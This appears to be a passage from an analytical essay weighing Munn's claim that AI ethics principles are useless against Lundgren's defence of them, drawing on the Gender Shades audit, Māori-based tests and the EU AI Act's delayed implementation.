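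Lundgren answers the charge of isolation differently. He says a guideline can require a better culture if the industry's is bad. The SHERPA guideline, for example, tells organisations to establish a culture that "strongly promotes ethical behavior" and has little tolerance for unethical behaviour. It also requires them to involve a wide range of people in reviewing a system.

An auditor could check the second of these fairly easily. The requirement about culture does badly on Lundgren's own test, because a non-ethicist would struggle to tell whether a company had met it. The companies that most need a new culture are also the least likely to adopt a voluntary guideline that requires one. Lundgren admits such requirements are no "silver bullet", and he gives no example of a company that changed because of them.

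### Whose fault is missing enforcement?

Lundgren accepts that guidelines have no force by themselves but denies that this is a fault in them, since someone else can enforce them. Munn's view is close to this, as he cites Rességuier and Rodrigues's point that ethics was never meant to serve as regulation. But Munn would put the effort elsewhere, while Lundgren would keep the guidelines and back them with something stronger.

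Lundgren's main example is the CE mark, which manufacturers put on products to declare that they meet European standards on matters such as health and safety. Companies make this declaration themselves, which Lundgren takes as a sign that the market can partly enforce standards on its own. But European law requires the mark on the products it covers, and authorities can remove falsely marked ones from sale. The example shows that self-certification can work when the law backs it, which is different from a company promising to follow its own principles.

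Lundgren also suggests that guidelines can grow into technical standards. This happened at the IEEE, an engineering association, which published a discussion document on ethical design that became the starting point for several standards. The example is evidence that principles can lead to something more exact, which counts against Munn's view that work on them is wasted, but it doesn't show that the standards changed any products.

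Lundgren's remaining proposal is that a company could declare in a legally binding form that it follows a particular guideline, making it liable if it does not. That would solve much of the enforcement problem, but he names no AI company that has done it. A company that wanted to avoid liability would have a strong reason to keep its principles voluntary.

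## Would justice, audits and law do better?

Munn calls principles "dangerous" because he claims they take resources away from better work, but he gives no figures. His claim would be stronger if he found, for example, a funder that turned down an audit project because it had already paid for a set of guidelines. He would also have to rule out that work on principles helps the work he prefers, say by giving auditors a standard or lawmakers a first draft.

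The claim is more plausible if political attention is the scarce resource. Nemitz thought that talk of ethics gave companies more time before legislation arrived, and a list of principles that took almost no effort to write could do a lot of harm that way. But this argument depends on whether laws came later than they otherwise would have.

### What Munn would do instead

Munn's broad alternative is AI justice, an idea taken from Iason Gabriel. Gabriel holds that an algorithm's moral properties come from the social system in which people use it, so nobody can judge it by inspecting the model alone. For instance, a program that flags welfare claims for fraud checks could be equally accurate for everyone and still do harm if officials cut off payments to everyone it flagged. Munn also wants people to ask who counts as "humanity" when companies promise to benefit it, since societies have often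 treated some racial and ethnic groups as less than human.

Munn wants organisations to consult the people who suffer most from AI but whom they rarely ask, such as children, migrants, people of colour and LGBTQIA+ communities. He also points to work on decolonising AI, which examines how inequalities from the colonial period persist in technology. He concedes that this work is at an early stage and that it is unclear what decolonising AI would involve or how anyone would do it.

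His narrow alternative is much more concrete. If a face-analysis program makes more mistakes on dark-skinned people because it learned mostly from pictures of light-skinned ones, developers can build a balanced dataset. They can also write a datasheet, which records how they collected a dataset, its limits and its suitable uses. A model card records similar information about a trained model, along with its test results for different demographic groups. Audits check the work itself, and Munn recommends a framework by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues that covers every stage of development.

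Since information alone doesn't fix anything, Munn adds accountability. He wants people harmed by a system to have a way to get it changed or switched off, backed by lawsuits, fines and bans. Law therefore enforces his other proposals rather than being a separate, third programme.

Munn's broad and narrow alternatives fit together less easily than he suggests. To support the broad one, AI justice, he cites Monika Zalnieriute, who thinks the focus on procedural matters such as transparency diverts attention from the power of technology companies. He also cites Julia Powles, who makes a similar complaint about the focus on bias. But transparency is one of the two aims of his narrow alternative, and his leading example is a study of bias.

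### "Knocking on open doors"

Justice is a poor replacement for fairness by Munn's own standards, because earlier in the article he includes it among the "contested concepts" that companies can define to suit themselves. His audit framework also depends on the principles he wants to replace. It lets developers check how well their work matches their organisation's principles, so an organisation without any would have to write some first.

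Lundgren accuses Munn of "knocking on open doors", since existing guidelines already contain most of his proposals. SHERPA's guideline requires organisations to involve people of different sexes, ages and ethnicities, and to inform affected workers in advance. The 2019 guidelines from the European Commission's expert group similarly called for auditability and redress, and recommended regulation, stakeholder participation and diverse design teams, according to Inside Privacy's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

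Published AI ethics principles only partly address justice. Jobin and colleagues found justice or fairness in 68 of their 84 documents, but they counted the two together. Of 15 lists in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Examples of international principles*, 11 mention fairness and only two mention justice by name. Most published lists cover fair treatment by a system, while Munn is concerned with the society around it. Still, Lundgren finds that wider concern in the Montreal declaration, which Munn had used to argue that principles are empty. The declaration says that AI must help end domination based on differences of power, wealth or knowledge.

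Lundgren says that many guidelines have already "enacted" Munn's proposals. Munn could reply that calling for audits in a guideline doesn't mean anyone carries them out. This is a good reply, but it makes his argument less original. If the guidelines already include the right demands, they still lack enforcement, and Lundgren agrees that they need help with that.

Much of Munn's own programme lacks enforcement too. He wants large technology companies to lead "by example" in consulting affected groups, although he considers their industry unethical. Companies can write datasheets and model cards about their own products without outside checks. His article ends by giving professional societies a role through "codes of conduct", although it earlier cites the code of one such society, the ACM, as evidence that codes don't work.

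### The interview and the Māori tests

Munn was more favourable to principles a month after his article appeared. In an interview published in *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics* (Hendrix, 2022), Mark Hansen of Columbia Journalism School asked him whether it was fruitless for the ACM to have a code. Munn said it wasn't, and called a code "good as a starting point" if the profession agreed on what its terms meant. Engineers might decide, for example, that transparency means showing users how a system reaches its decisions rather than sharing all the data. His article had called this kind of operationalisation "difficult or even impossible".

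He also told Hansen that policymakers should turn principles such as fairness into laws backed by fines and other punishments. His example was a Chinese rule against using algorithms to charge people different prices for the same thing. He was critical of China in other respects, but liked the rule because programmers could implement it and the state could enforce it. This treats principles as a basis for law, which is close to Lundgren's view and hard to reconcile with calling them "useless". When asked what chief executives should do, he recommended "hard introspection", which is no more enforceable than a published principle.

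The journal *AI & Society* received another article from Munn on 7 August 2022, five days after *AI and Ethics* had accepted the first. In it, Munn (2023), in *The five tests*, proposes designing and judging AI by "indigenous Māori principles". He adapts five tests that the Māori scholar Sir Hirini Moko Mead devised for new and controversial issues:

- **Tapu** concerns what is sacred or prohibited. A face-recognition database that stores pictures of the living and the dead together may fail, because the dead have a high tapu status.
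- **Mauri** concerns the life force of people and places, including the environment.
- **Take-utu-ea** asks whether those responsible for a breach have made a response that restores the balance.
- **Precedent** looks for guidance in traditional stories and past events.
- **Principles** is a fallback for cases the other tests don't settle. It covers values such as hospitality and care for relatives, and ends with *tika*, or whether something is right.

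To assess mauri, Munn suggests a scoring method that others developed for water quality. In one case, the ecosystem had a weight of 40 per cent, the subtribe 30, the community 20 and the family 10. Each gets a score from −2, if a project would destroy mauri, to +2, if it would enhance it. Suppose a data centre scores −2 for the ecosystem and +1 for everything else. The weighted total is −0.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.2, so it would do more harm than good. With equal weights, the total would be +0.25 and the data centre would pass.

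The result therefore depends on who sets the weights. In the water model, the community and other participants set them. But Munn proposes weighting the five tests as a whole by what matters to the AI developer and the end-users. A developer could give little weight to a test its product fails, and someone whose face is in a database may be neither a developer nor a user.

The term "right" is also no more precise than "beneficence". Munn calls his measures "somewhat improvised and incomplete" but argues that products and policies improve through repeated attempts. Lundgren asks for the same patience with AI guidelines. Munn also fears that companies will repeat Māori values to gain prestige, and asks for a shift to "hard law".

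But the two articles are partly compatible. Munn objects to universal lists that no community has the authority to interpret, whereas Mead's tests belong to a tradition with its own experts and customs, much as medical principles belong to a profession with ethics committees. Munn's more defensible position, which is much narrower than the thesis in his title, seems to be that principles can work where a particular community interprets them and the law enforces the result.

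### What an audit achieved

Munn admires Gender Shades, a study of bias by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested software that classifies faces as male or female, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. Their test set had similar numbers of men and women and of lighter and darker faces. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, all three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8 to 34.7 per cent. For lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's error rate was 0.0 per cent and IBM's was 0.3 per cent.

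Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. IBM took 66 days to release a new version, and the other two took about 190. That August, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among the four groups (darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women and men).

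| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |

The gaps narrowed mainly because the programs improved on the faces they had handled worst, and overall error also fell. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. But IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they announced their updates, so their improvements are unlikely to be a coincidence.

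This is better evidence for audits than anyone in the dispute has produced for principles, and it supports Munn's preference for specific, measurable goals. It fits less well with his charge that AI ethics principles are toothless, because no law required the companies to respond. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors at once put pressure on each to keep up with the others.

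Accuracy was also open to interpretation. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 per cent. IBM had counted only predictions with a confidence score above 99 per cent. Munn expects this sort of convenient definition from companies that promise fairness, but here outsiders could find the reason for the difference and judge which figure was more useful.

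The improvement didn't necessarily extend to other tasks. In 2019, the American standards institute NIST studied 189 algorithms, including ones that check whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM also built a more diverse dataset from Flickr pictures whose posters hadn't agreed to this use. It was trying to make its software fairer, but it did so by intruding on people's privacy, and an accuracy test can't determine whether that was acceptable.

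It also cannot determine whether the police should use face recognition at all, which is a question for AI justice. Gender Shades, though narrow, still helped the cause of AI justice. Civil rights groups cited it in campaigns against police use, and several American cities restricted or banned the technology. In June 2020, during protests over racial equality, IBM left the market, and Microsoft and Amazon stopped or paused sales to the police.

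Within four months of the study's publication, Microsoft had also set up an ethics committee and IBM had published a list of principles, the kind of measures Munn objects to. Both companies improved their software too, so in this case working on principles didn't keep them from fixing it.

### From guidelines to law in Europe

The European Commission proposed a binding law, the AI Act, two years after its expert group published the ethics guidelines that Metzinger attacked. The Act came into force in August 2024. Recital 27, part of its explanatory preamble, restates the guidelines' seven principles. According to Recital 7, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the common rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account.

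In *From Principles to Process* (2025), the legal scholar Kinfe Yilma describes such principles as "a temporary way station" to permanent law. This counts against Munn's view that they are a dead end. But a mention in the preamble doesn't show how much the guidelines changed the Act. The two years before the proposal may have been the delay that Nemitz feared or the time it took to prepare a law, and the dates alone don't show which.

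Part of the Act has also been delayed. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, as the law firm CMS (2026) notes. The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026. Days before the deadline, an amendment moved it to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which the National Law Review says include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028.

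Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A high-risk system that conforms to the official European standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so the standards serve as detailed instructions for companies. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

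Munn was therefore right that turning principles into checkable requirements is hard, and Lundgren was too relaxed about it. But the delay is equally a problem for Munn's own proposal, because the fines he wants depend on the same requirements. Meanwhile, the people Munn worries about most, such as job applicants and suspects, must wait for the Act's protection.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the opposite direction. She thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment only gives Brussels more time. However, the amendment kept the rules already in force and added new prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026, so it wasn't a general retreat.

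The Act's preamble also includes Munn's narrower tools, though as voluntary measures that companies can ignore without being fined. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 165* lists model and data cards as examples of industry best practice for companies that adopt codes of conduct for lower-risk systems.

Outside Europe, Yilma finds few comparable laws. Britain issued non-binding guidance, and close to a dozen African countries have adopted national AI strategies, which often include ethical principles. Munn could see this as evidence that principles take the place of law. These governments may also have been slow to legislate anyway, in which case abandoning the principles would leave people with even less to hold a company to.
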